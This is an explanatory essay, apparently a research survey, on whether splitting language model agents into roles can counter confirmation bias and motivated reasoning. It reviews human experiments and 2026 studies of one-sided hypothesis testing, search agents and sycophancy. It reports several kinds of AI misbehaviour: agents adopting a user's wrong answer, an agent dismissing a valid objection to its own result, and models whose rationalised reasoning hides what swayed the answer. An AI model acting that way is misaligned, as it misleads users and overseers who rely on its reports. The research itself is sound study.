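# Splitting language model agents into roles to counter motivated reasoning and confirmation bias

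## What are the two biases, and what does it mean to split an agent into roles?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or weight evidence in favour of what one already believes over evidence against it. Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion because the reasoner wants it or is rewarded for it, rather than because the evidence supports it. Psychologists have documented both in people for decades. People now worry about the same biases in language model agents, which are programs built on systems such as ChatGPT or Claude that investigate, plan and act over many steps with little supervision. Some people who think about agent design hope to limit both biases by splitting an agent into roles, so that one part proposes a conclusion, another must look for evidence against it, and a third decides.

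### Believing and wanting

Raymond Nickerson's review *Confirmation Bias* (1998), a standard source for the term, distinguishes confirmation bias from deliberate advocacy. A lawyer knows when she is building a one-sided case, whereas someone with confirmation bias gathers and reads evidence in much the same way but thinks she is weighing it fairly.

Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is the usual source on motivated reasoning. Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules of inference that would support it, and accept it only if they can put together a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Evidence therefore still limits what they can believe, but what they want to believe affects which evidence they recall.

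The two biases can pull in opposite directions. A patient waiting for a biopsy result might believe that her lump is malignant but hope that it is benign. Confirmation bias would lead her to dwell on the bad signs, and motivated reasoning on the good ones. Seth Herd, a former cognitive neuroscientist who now works on AI alignment, argues in an answer to the LessWrong question *Which Biases are most important to Overcome* (2024) that such cases are less common than one might think, because people usually like being right and dislike having to rebuild their other beliefs. He treats the two biases as largely one problem because what people find comfortable to believe is mostly what they already believe.

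The best-known demonstration of how people test their beliefs is a number game that Peter Wason described in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). The experimenter tells the player that the triple 2-4-6 fits a secret rule. The player proposes other triples, is told whether each one fits, and announces the rule when she feels sure of it. Suppose she guesses "even numbers rising by two". She tries 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hears "yes" both times, and announces her rule. She is wrong, because the true rule is "any rising numbers".

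She learned little from her tests because her guess and the true rule both predicted a yes. If she had tried 1-2-3, her guess would have predicted a no, but the answer would have been yes, and that one test would have disproved her guess. Only six of Wason's 29 players found the rule without announcing a wrong one first.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that testing cases you expect to fit a guess can expose an error that testing cases you expect to fail would miss. Suppose the player still guesses "even numbers rising by two", but the true rule is "even numbers rising by two, none of them above 10". She expects 8-10-12 to fit, so a "no" refutes her guess. She expects 1-2-3 to fail, so a "no" doesn't reveal her error. Wason's rule was so broad that every triple fitting the player's guess also fit the rule,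 so testing those triples could never refute the guess. His players may have been following a habit that works well elsewhere but fails in his game.

A critic's instructions should therefore call for a test whose result would be different if the guess were false, rather than say "Try something you expect to fail." Which test that is depends on the rival explanations.

Besides Wason's game, evidence for confirmation bias comes from a common kind of experiment in which people choose which of several articles to read, some of which agree with them. Hart and colleagues (2009) pooled such studies in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* and found an odds ratio of 1.92 in favour of material that agreed with the reader. Thinking longer does not reliably help. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) gave people time to assess political arguments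 and told them to be objective. Those with the strongest views and the most knowledge still spent 25 to 50% longer on the arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to criticise them.

Separating the effect of wanting something to be true from the effect of believing it takes a cleverer experiment. Wason also devised a card puzzle called the selection task, in which each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The player sees A, K, 7 and 4, and must test the rule that every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. She should turn over the A and the 4, since only a vowel paired with an even number can break the rule. Most people don't turn over the 4. In the 228 experiments that Ragni and colleagues (2017) pooled in *The Wason Selection Task*, only about a quarter of players turned over the equivalent card. In *Motivated Reasoning and the Wason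 Selection Task*, Dawson and colleagues (2002) used rules that some players had reason to dislike, such as one implying that they might die early. About half of these players properly looked for the disconfirming case, compared with about 15% of the others.

So wanting a particular answer can improve a test as well as spoil it. The players who wanted the rule to be false looked for evidence in the right place. This gives some reason to hope that a separate critic, whose only job is to refute, would look there too, though a program instructed to criticise is rather different from a person who fears for her life.

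Outside such experiments, the two biases are hard to tell apart. *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (Little, 2025) proves that if a researcher has only a proxy for what people want, such as their political party, and hasn't measured their prior beliefs, then people with different prior beliefs and no preferences could have produced exactly the same data. *Of Preferences and Priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) measured prior beliefs and found that preferences had a separate effect on how harshly people judged a study's methods. The same difficulty arises in experiments on language models, because a model that defends an answer may be sticking to what it has already concluded or favouring the kind of answer that its training rewarded.

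### Models, agents and roles

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it. The prompt is the text that a person or another program sends to the model. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output: the prompt, any documents supplied with it, and whatever the model has written so far. A model ordinarily keeps nothing from one call to the next unless someone puts it back into the context.

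A language model agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools and its own earlier output. Suppose a company asks one to find out why its sales fell in March. The agent queries the sales database, reads the result, writes down a hunch that a price rise is to blame, and runs another query. The hunch stays in its context and can influence every later query. If the agent compares only products whose price went up, it makes the same mistake as someone who tests only sequences like 8-10-12, because it never checks whether sales also fell for products whose price didn't rise.

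The scaffold is the ordinary program code around the model that fixes which prompts go to the model, in what order and with what information. It can split an agent into roles, which are separately prompted calls to a model, each with its own task. In the sales example, one call acts as the author and proposes the price rise as the cause. A second call acts as the reviewer, which checks the author's proposal and can change or reject it. The scaffold might prompt the reviewer to look for counter-evidence, meaning evidence or argument against the conclusion the agent currently favours. Here that could be products whose sales fell even though their price stayed the same. A third call acts as the judge, which reads both sides and decides.

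All three roles may run on the same model, with different instructions and contexts. The choice of context may matter as much as the instruction. A reviewer that sees the author's whole train of thought starts from the author's framing. Designers can instead give it a fresh context that contains only, say, the claim and the data. However, if the model lacks some knowledge, it will lack it in every role.

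There are other ways to arrange the calls. In a committee, several roles each give an answer, and a vote or a judge combines them. In a debate, the roles read one another's output and reply to it before the final decision.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of internal numbers on which its behaviour depends. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things, a scoring rule rewards some of the results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The essay *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes the designer's task as defining a reward for actions that produce the desired states, and notes that it is difficult to write a reward that properly encodes the goal. For example, if people score the answers and like to hear that they are right, agreement earns reward whether or not it is correct. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency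 to agree with the view of the user or other party it is answering.

This is why the definition of motivated reasoning includes reward as well as wanting. We can ask whether a language model's reasoning leans toward the conclusions its training rewarded without settling whether the model wants anything.

An outcome reward is a training signal that scores only the final result. In the sales example, it would reward a correct diagnosis regardless of how the reviewer behaved. End-to-end training means training all of an agent's roles together on the result of the whole system.

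### Where the proposal comes from

According to the forum's index page *Heuristics and Biases*, a user called abstractapplic asked on 1 December 2024 which flaws in human reasoning do the most damage and have no hidden benefit. Herd, who had spent four years studying the brain basis of cognitive biases on a programme funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, named motivated reasoning together with confirmation bias. The idea of using roles against these two biases in particular came up in the discussion beneath that answer.

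He described two mechanisms. The first is that confirming evidence comes to mind more easily, because a belief has stronger associations with the facts that support it. The second, which he considered more powerful, is that people flinch away from a thought before it has fully formed, because the brain predicts that it will end in admitting an error and revising many connected beliefs.

A commenter then asked how to design an agent that could work on its own for months and was immune to this bias. Herd replied with links to his earlier posts on agents, but the commenter pointed out that these barely discussed biases. Herd apologised and suggested that motivated reasoning might have led him to assume the question was about his favourite topic.

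His second answer was that agents would probably have weaker forms of both biases than people do. They lack the pride and shame that drive the flinch, but they learn from text written by people who felt both, and that text presumably carries the same lopsided associations. Training adds a further bias toward the kinds of answers that people or rules scored highly. He proposed a scripted review, in which the scaffold checks whether a decision is important enough and, if so, makes further calls to look for evidence against the favoured view. He said he had not thought about the matter before, and he expected the system to be less biased on average but to use considerably more computation.

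The commenter asked why a prompt should do better than a note on a person's desk telling her to spend ten minutes on the evidence against her view, since such notes help only somewhat. Herd replied that a person has to care enough to make a habit of it, and most people have little reason to, because sharing the beliefs of friends and family serves them well. A scaffold, by contrast, runs the check every time. This is a good answer, but it only guarantees that the check takes place. A model told to argue against its own conclusion might still do so as half-heartedly as the person with the note.

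The commenter then raised a harder objection. Developers would presumably train the whole system, and if the anti-bias structure lowered its score, training would work against it. If the structure raised the score, a version of it ought to appear in the weights without any script. Herd doubted that this kind of training would play a large part, but the two were using "end-to-end training" differently. The commenter meant the training that had produced reasoning models such as DeepSeek's r1, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, while Herd meant training the outer loop that organises the calls as well.

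The exchange leaves three questions. The first is whether language models have either bias. Herd was reasoning from how people and their texts work, and he wondered whether anyone had measured either bias in language models separately from sycophancy. The second is whether splitting the agent into roles corrects the bias, or whether a reviewer built from the same model makes the same mistakes in a more critical tone. The third is whether any benefit lasts once developers train the system on its results.

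## Do agents favour evidence for what they already believe, and does telling them to look for the opposite help?

The simplest way to counter confirmation bias in an agent is to add a sentence to its prompt telling it to look for evidence against its own view. This takes very little effort, so splitting the agent into roles is only worthwhile if it works better than a single agent with that instruction. Two experiments from 2026 measured how much the instruction helps. In one, language models played Wason's number game. In the other, they searched a small collection of documents after a user had suggested a wrong answer.

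### Wason's game with language models

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave each model three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule and then proposed three new numbers as a test. The researchers told it whether the new numbers fit the rule, but never whether its guess was right. Because the model had to state a guess before every test, they could see whether it only tried numbers that fit its guess.

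The starting numbers always fit several of the researchers' rules. For example, -1, -81 and -91 fit four: the numbers are all negative, they all end in 1, they are in descending order, and the third is the smallest. Each of these rules was the hidden one in a separate game. The full test had 80 games.

A test is compatible if its numbers fit the model's latest guess at the rule, and incompatible otherwise. The measure of bias is the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible ones, counted up to the first correct guess, or over the whole game if the model never finds the rule. A ratio of 0.15 means about one incompatible test for every seven compatible ones.

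In an example from the paper, the starting numbers are (12, -36, -36) and the hidden rule is "all even". The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tries (2, 4, 4) and (4, 6, 6), which are compatible with its guess, and gets "yes" both times. If it had tried an incompatible test such as (2, 4, 6), the "yes" would have shown that its guess was wrong.

The eleven models in the paper include three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 counted twice, once with a chain of thought before each answer ("thinking mode") and once without, so only eight are distinct. All eleven ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with incompatible-to-compatible ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. They solved between 6% and 73% of the games. GPT-4o solved nine of its 80 games, all on its first guess, so its tests did not help it solve any.

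Jhaveri and colleagues then added one of two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under Think-in-Opposites, the model picks a feature of the starting numbers, imagines a triple with the opposite feature, and tests whether it still fits the rule. If the numbers descend, for instance, it might try some that ascend. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) had found that human players trained this way discovered the rule more often and sooner. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (2025), the same researchers found that a simple prompt nearly doubled people's success rate.

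Under the other instruction, Dual-Goal, the model has to find two rules, one for the triples that fit the hidden rule (labelled "DAX") and one for all the others ("MED"). It can't describe the MED triples well until it has found some, which encourages it to test triples that don't fit its current guess.

According to the paper's abstract, the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The full results show that these figures cover only the six cases with thinking, where success rose to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. In the five cases without thinking, success started at 19%, rose to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. Across all eleven cases, the average works out to a rise from about 32% to 39%.

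The gains varied even among the thinking models. Think-in-Opposites took Qwen3-32B from 41% to 61% and raised its ratio from 0.14 to 0.54. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best player, only went from 73% to 78% with either instruction. Which instruction worked better also depended on the type of rule. On rules about signs, such as "all negative", Dual-Goal took Gemini from 6 of 15 games to 14, while Think-in-Opposites made no difference. On rules about odd and even numbers, Dual-Goal cut its score from 13 of 15 to 8. The samples are small, but they suggest there is no single best way to tell a model to look for the opposite.

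Some of the gain could come from the instructions making models reason for longer. Qwen3-8B wrote over 50% more per turn under Think-in-Opposites. But QwQ-32B wrote 17% less and still rose from 50% to 59%, so longer reasoning can't explain all of the gain.

Thinking mode raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models but also made their tests much more one-sided. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. One possible reason is that the ratio counts every incompatible test, whether or not the model meant to challenge its guess. A model that answers at once may carelessly propose numbers that don't fit its guess. Thinking may also help a model draw the right conclusion from whatever results it gets.

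Klayman and Ha showed that a compatible test can also refute a guess, so a higher ratio isn't always better. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticised the earlier experiment for overlooking this, and designed a game in which the model usually starts with a guess that is too narrow. For example, the model might see a bat, a seabird and a small primate when the hidden category is "animal". If it guesses "vertebrate", naming more vertebrates will never expose the error, so it has to try something like a beetle.

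Bertolazzi and colleagues tested twelve mostly newer models on 100 such games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of them and expected only 27% of its tests to confirm its guess. Models without a reasoning stage expected confirmation from 66% to 82% of their tests and won 33% to 41% of their games. Across the twelve models, those that ran more confirming tests tended to be less successful (a rank correlation of -0.78). Most of the stronger reasoning models were less one-sided, unlike Qwen3 in thinking mode, but the two experiments used different models and measured bias differently. Small reasoning models still did badly, and GPT-5-Nano won only 12% of its games.

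This correlation doesn't prove that better tests cause more wins, since a capable model may be good at both testing and guessing. The added instructions are better evidence of causation, because they change how the same model plays.

Jhaveri and colleagues also ran a shorter version of the game in which they gave three Qwen3 models a list of twelve possible rules and told them that all were equally likely. In this version, Qwen3-32B had a ratio of 1.0 without any instruction, compared with 0.14 in the main game. It won 77% of these games, and Think-in-Opposites added only two points. The researchers attributed the small gain to the easier task. Much of the bias in the main game may also have come from not having thought of any rival rule to test. In that case, a critic that proposes rival explanations might be more useful than one that only objects.

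### Training the habit into a model

To get a model to test its guesses properly without a reminder, Jhaveri and colleagues collected 72,000 tests that a Qwen3 model had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, from both won and lost games. They then trained a model to produce the same tests from the ordinary prompt. After training on its own outputs, Qwen3-32B solved 64% of games, about as many as it did with the instruction. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% after training on its own outputs, an increase just short of statistical significance, and to 59% after training on the larger model's outputs.

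The researchers then gave the trained models a different puzzle, the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists devised for children. Objects called blickets turn on a machine. The player puts objects on the machine to find out which ones are blickets and whether the machine needs one blicket or all of them. Training on the number game raised Qwen3-32B's score on this puzzle from 57% to 77%, but barely changed Qwen3-8B's (32% to 34%). Adding a Think-in-Opposites prompt to the untrained Qwen3-32B helped more than training, raising its score to 86%.

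When a model got a competition mathematics problem wrong, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. After training, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025, up from 33%, and 40% of those in a harder set, up from 30%. The larger Qwen3-32B gained too little to rule out chance.

So the training carried over to new tasks, but to a different one for each model size. The mathematics test is also easier than what an agent usually faces, because someone tells the model that its answer is wrong. The test measures whether the model then changes course, whereas an agent with a mistaken theory about last month's sales has to discover the mistake itself.

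The commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that if an anti-bias structure was useful, training should put a version of it into the weights. These results show that training can do this, at least for a simple habit of testing. But the models here learned by copying good examples, whereas the commenter meant training that rewards outcomes.

### Where a searching agent loses the evidence

The number game is very different from the work that people give to agents, but agents that search for documents seem to have a similar problem. *FALCA* (2026), which describes a method for training such agents, says one of their main failures is that they keep looking for support for an early candidate answer and rarely try to refute it.

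In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten recent models on fictional questions, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. One question asks who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In the accompanying documents, three firsthand records from the time support the right author, Dagny Vantiel, and three later records support the wrong one, Maren Corvane. The other documents are irrelevant. The agent can make eight calls in total, each to run a keyword search or open a document. A search returns up to three titles with a short snippet from each.

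In some trials the agent receives only the question, while in others the user adds that he thinks the answer is Maren Corvane but isn't sure, and asks the agent to check. Xiao and Yu compared the two conditions across 200 collections per model.

The agent's searches may never retrieve the counter-evidence, the agent may not open it once retrieved, or the agent may open it and still give the user's answer. The researchers had labelled every document in advance, so they could see which of these three stages changed when the user made the wrong suggestion.

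The table shows Xiao and Yu's results in percentage points. The last two columns show how accuracy changed when they kept the wrong suggestion and added an instruction to the agent's prompt.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Main stage of the loss | With "search for evidence against your hypothesis" | With "read both sides" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | not retrieved | +30.0 | +16.5 |
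| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | not retrieved | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | not opened | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | opened but overruled | -10.5 | -12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | opened but overruled | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | opened but overruled | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | none | -1.0 | -2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | none | not tested | not tested |
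| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | none | not tested | not tested |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison.

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. Luna found some in 76% of trials without the suggestion and in about 20% with it. The suggestion also raised the share of its queries that contained the suggested name from 14% to 79%. Searching for a name to check it is like testing 8-10-12, because the search mostly returns documents that support it. This search tool makes the problem worse because it matches keywords and returns only three documents, and exactly three documents support the wrong name. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't tell whether Luna preferred the user's answer or just repeated the user's words. A search tool that matched meaning might have returned evidence for both sides.

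Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence but left it closed. It opened some in 58% of trials without the suggestion and in 26% with it.

Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 still opened the counter-evidence in most trials, but often disregarded it. In trials where GLM-5 opened some of it, the model gave the wrong answer 25% of the time with the suggestion and 1% without it. For MiniMax the figures were 45% and 23%, so it had trouble weighing the records even without the suggestion.

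*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which diagnoses agents' failures on research tasks, describes an agent that raised a valid objection to its own conclusion and then dismissed it. The agent had created synthetic data to test a hypothesis, and reported that the hypothesis was false because no model scored above 85%. In its discussion, it asked whether its data might be harder than real data, but rejected this possibility with three arguments that didn't address it. An earlier version of the data, with a stronger signal, had produced a score of 100%. Asking this agent to consider an alternative explanation would have achieved little, since it had already done so.

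### When the instruction helps and when it hurts

The first of the two instructions in the table tells the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before it answers. The second, "read both sides", tells it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it has seen. The researchers tried both instructions on five of the six models that the wrong suggestion had harmed. Searching for counter-evidence raised accuracy more than reading both sides in four of the five, and it almost cancelled the damage to GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading both sides did little for Qwen3-Next, perhaps because it only covers candidates the agent has already seen.

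GLM-5 improved by 30 points with almost no change in how often it opened counter-evidence, so the instruction seems to have changed how the model used the documents rather than which ones it read. MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

It is unclear why MiniMax got worse. It may sometimes have reached the right answer and then, as instructed, searched for evidence against it. More counter-evidence only helps a model that can weigh it, so a separate reviewer that fetches counter-evidence would probably help GPT-5.6 more than MiniMax, which needs a better judge of the evidence.

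Xiao and Yu treat these results as exploratory. They tested the instructions only when the user was wrong. An agent that always searches for evidence against its current view will sometimes abandon a correct answer, and this experiment can't show how often. The documents are also only about 17 words long, so the agent doesn't have to find the important sentence in a long report.

### Dead ends

Xiao and Yu tested whether an agent stays on the wrong track when its context contains a record of its own failed searches. In one question, the agent must find which organisation the curator of the fictional "Norwick Trials" founded. It can find the answer by following four linked documents, but another trail, through the organising committee, leads nowhere. They inserted ten searches along the dead-end trail into the agent's context, as if it had already run them, and asked it to continue. For comparison,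 they instead inserted an equally long record of irrelevant searches. They counted the agent as having switched to the productive trail if it ran at least one search that mostly returned documents from that trail.

With no record, all nine models tested switched every time. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of trials after the irrelevant record but in only 23.5% after the dead-end record, so the length of the record explains only a small part of the drop. Seven other models switched 4 to 17 percentage points less often after the dead-end record than after the irrelevant one, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected. Most of these models can therefore abandon a dead end, but a record of one usually makes them somewhat less likely to do so.

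People tend to stick with a failing plan more when they chose it themselves. To test agents for this, the researchers gave them a summary of the same steps, labelled either as their own work or as a previous assistant's notes. They found no detectable difference in any of the ten models, and could rule out an effect larger than 5 points in eight. Barkett, Long and Kröger had found something similar in a business game in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025). OpenAI's o4-mini played a finance executive with $20 million to divide between two divisions. On average it gave a failing division $4.65 million if it had funded that division itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had.

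If agents are no more likely to defend their own work than someone else's, telling a reviewer that somebody else did the work may not make it more critical. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, the failed searches themselves got the agents stuck, and a reviewer that reads the record of those searches may get stuck in the same place. Giving the reviewer a fresh context without that record looks more promising.

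### The agent's belief or the user's?

Confirmation bias concerns what the agent already believes, but in the Tannerholt trials the belief came from the user. An agent that searches for "Maren Corvane" and reports that she wrote the tables may be showing confirmation bias, trusting the user, or being sycophantic. Xiao and Yu say their results fit any of these explanations.

When the user suggested the right name, accuracy rose by between 2 and 30.5 points. GPT-5.6 Luna gained the most from a right suggestion and lost the most from a wrong one, so it seems to follow the user either way. When the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were small and inconsistent, except for a clear improvement of 9.5 points in GLM-5. This doesn't show that agents treat their own beliefs fairly, because the names are fictional and an agent that hasn't read anything yet has no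 reason to be confident in its first hypothesis.

The order of search results can change an agent's answer even when the user gives no hint. In another set of trials, Xiao and Yu put three documents on the first page of results: one supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one neutral. They changed only which of the two opposing documents came first. The agent had only three calls, enough to search once and open both of them. Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models 8 to 66 points more likely to give the wrong answer.

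Those nine include the three Claude models that had withstood the user's wrong suggestion. Opus 5 became 26 points more likely to give the wrong answer. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the document supporting the right one, but it didn't open that document in the other 142. When the researchers put all the evidence into the prompt, the order made no detectable difference to nine of the ten models. This suggests that a searching agent can settle on an answer before it looks at the evidence for the other side, although reading everything at once differs from searching in other ways.

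Confirmation bias could explain the effect of order, but an agent might also reasonably assume that a search tool puts the more reliable document first. Sycophancy toward a user can't explain the effect. The number games are better evidence that models favour their own beliefs, because the model makes its own guess without a suggestion from a person or a search ranking.

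## Do models reason toward conclusions they have a reason to favour?

Someone playing the number game can test her guess one-sidedly without caring whether it is true. Motivated reasoning also requires a reason to favour one conclusion. Herd suggested two sources of motivated reasoning in models, the human text they learn from and the answers their training rewards.

### Habits picked up from human text

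If models learn motivated reasoning from human text, whatever triggers it in people should also trigger it in models. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four experiments on American political opinion with seven models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models read the original materials and were not told to play a particular person.

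In one of these experiments, people gave their opinion of a 2007 energy law after learning the party leaders' positions on it. Those who expected to justify their party affiliation moved toward their own party's position. In another, people read arguments about oil drilling or an immigration bill. When they learned that the parties were sharply divided on the issue, they sided with their own party and rated its arguments stronger.

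Pate and colleagues checked whether the conditions that raised support among people also raised it in the models. Of 25 comparisons, only two showed a significant positive correlation, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The models' ratings of the arguments about drilling and immigration were closer to people's, with correlations between about 0.47 and 0.65 for six of the seven models. But the models' opinions didn't follow these ratings. The models tended to rate the arguments against drilling as stronger, yet became more supportive of drilling.

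This is evidence against the idea that models simply copy human motivated reasoning. However, the experiments rely largely on provoking party loyalty, which a model may not have if its prompt gives it no party.

Other human-like biases do seem to come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Instruction tuning follows, in which the model learns from example requests and answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned copies of each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer toward it. Tuned copies that shared pretraining had more similar biases than those that shared instruction data.

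Some of these biases appeared only after tuning, but pretraining seemed to determine their direction. Belief bias, for example, is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, which runs from -1 to 1, both models started near zero, and instruction tuning moved T5 to 0.50 and OLMo to -0.32. Most copies kept their model's direction even when tuned on the other model's data. However, the two models differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, and the experiment didn't isolate motivated reasoning. Human text is a plausible source of motivated reasoning in models, but nobody has shown this directly.

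### Answers that training rewards

Herd described sycophancy as the model's version of motivated reasoning. A sycophantic model leans toward conclusions its user would like, much as a person leans toward conclusions she would like to be true. The usual explanation is that sycophancy comes from the stage after instruction tuning, when developers train the model toward answers that people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) takes this view and cites studies in which some kinds of sycophancy increased after such training.

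*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference training makes models sycophantic, using three families of open models with copies available from each major stage of training. Its three tests measured how often a model echoes the user's opinions, drops a correct answer when the user objects, and flatters people who ask for advice. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. SmolLM3 agreed with the user's opinions 71% of the time after pretraining and 92% after instruction tuning, and preference training left that figure unchanged. The largest rise after instruction tuning was in OLMo 3, which went from 82% to 93.5% with a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

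Training on people's preferences is therefore probably not the main source of sycophancy in these models. It could still contribute indirectly if a chatbot trained this way wrote some of the examples for instruction tuning.

Counting how often a model switches to the user's answer can also be misleading. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that a model switches only if the suggestion outweighs its original confidence. They define the gap between the two answers as the log probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push as how much the suggestion shrinks that gap.

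Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and a wrong answer 10%. The natural log of their ratio is about 1.95. A user then suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities become 45% and 30%. The log ratio falls by 1.54 to 0.41, but the model keeps its answer. A less confident model that starts at 50% and 25% has a log ratio of only 0.69, so the same shift would make it switch to the wrong answer. If we counted only the switches, the second model would look sycophantic and the first would look unaffected, although the suggestion shifted both equally.

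Yao and colleagues tested 13 model checkpoints from different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained already shifted toward an answer that somebody claimed was right, and they shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Models could well learn this from human text, since experts are right more often than other people.

Backing down in conversation, by contrast, came mainly from training after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every later version dropped correct answers more often than its pretrained original did, regardless of how confident it had been in them.

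Yang and colleagues got a different result. Their three pretrained models abandoned 59% to 78% of correct answers under pressure, and all three abandoned a smaller share after instruction tuning. But their simulated users gave reasons and citations as well as plain disagreement, and the questions called for free-form answers rather than multiple choice. Training after pretraining does seem to teach models to give in to an objection that comes without reasons, but neither experiment shows that rewarding models for pleasing people causes this.

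### Giving a model a side

A model behaves more like a partisan when the prompt tells it to be one. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open and commercial models with eight personas based on four political and demographic attributes. The models had to tell true headlines from misinformation and work out what some numerical evidence showed, two tasks taken from experiments on people.

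Personas made the models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to interpret evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. Both figures are the largest effects, and the 90% is a relative increase, which could mean a rise from 40% correct to 76%. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed. In the number game, an added instruction helped models with a chain of thought, so one-sided testing may be easier to correct with a prompt than partisanship.

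These results fit Herd's first source. Partisans wrote some of the text that models learn from, and a persona may lead the model to reproduce how they read evidence. But a model with a conservative persona may just be predicting what a conservative would say, which is arguably what it was prompted to do. Pate and colleagues compared their results with the persona experiments and left open whether sycophancy explains the difference.

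### Defending a choice

A model might also favour a conclusion because it has already chosen it. People tend to see an option more favourably once they have picked it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), looked for this bias in 19 models. In one call, the model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. In a second call, the model was told which candidate had won and interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o then scored each interpretation from -5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable).

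All the models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably, while most interpreted the winner's favourably or neutrally. The researchers gave the same kind of task to 284 people, whose scores averaged 2.11 for the option they had chosen and -2.17 for the other. Many of the models showed less bias than these people did. When the researchers changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the prompt, the average score rose from 2.30 to 3.50 for the chosen option and fell from -1.6 to -2.3 for the other.

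The second call hadn't made the choice, so just learning the outcome seems to have influenced its reading of the traits. A reviewer that learns the author's decision before looking at the options could have the same problem. However, the request to explain a winner's traits may have sounded like a request to justify the decision.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes a related bias, in which a model was less likely to change its earlier answer when the answer was shown to it. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference.

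Xiao and Yu, by contrast, found that agents were no more attached to a record of searches when it was labelled as their own. This may be because a list of searches contains no conclusion to defend. If so, it may be worth telling a reviewer that somebody else wrote the answer it is checking.

### Reasons written after the answer

All of these experiments judge a model by what it writes. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) instead examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply in which the model appeared to have already given the answer, or a formatting tag that marked one option as correct.

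Reasoning counted as motivated if the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, and as aligned if the model would have given that answer anyway. The most effective hint was what appeared to be the model's own earlier answer, ahead of the expert's opinion, and the tag was the least effective.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate predictor, to tell from the activations whether a case was motivated. They used only cases in which the chain of thought never mentioned the hint. For comparison, they asked GPT-5 nano to make the same judgement after reading the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. A probe using activations from the end of the reasoning beat GPT-5 nano on all three models, though by less on Llama. A probe using activations from before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano.

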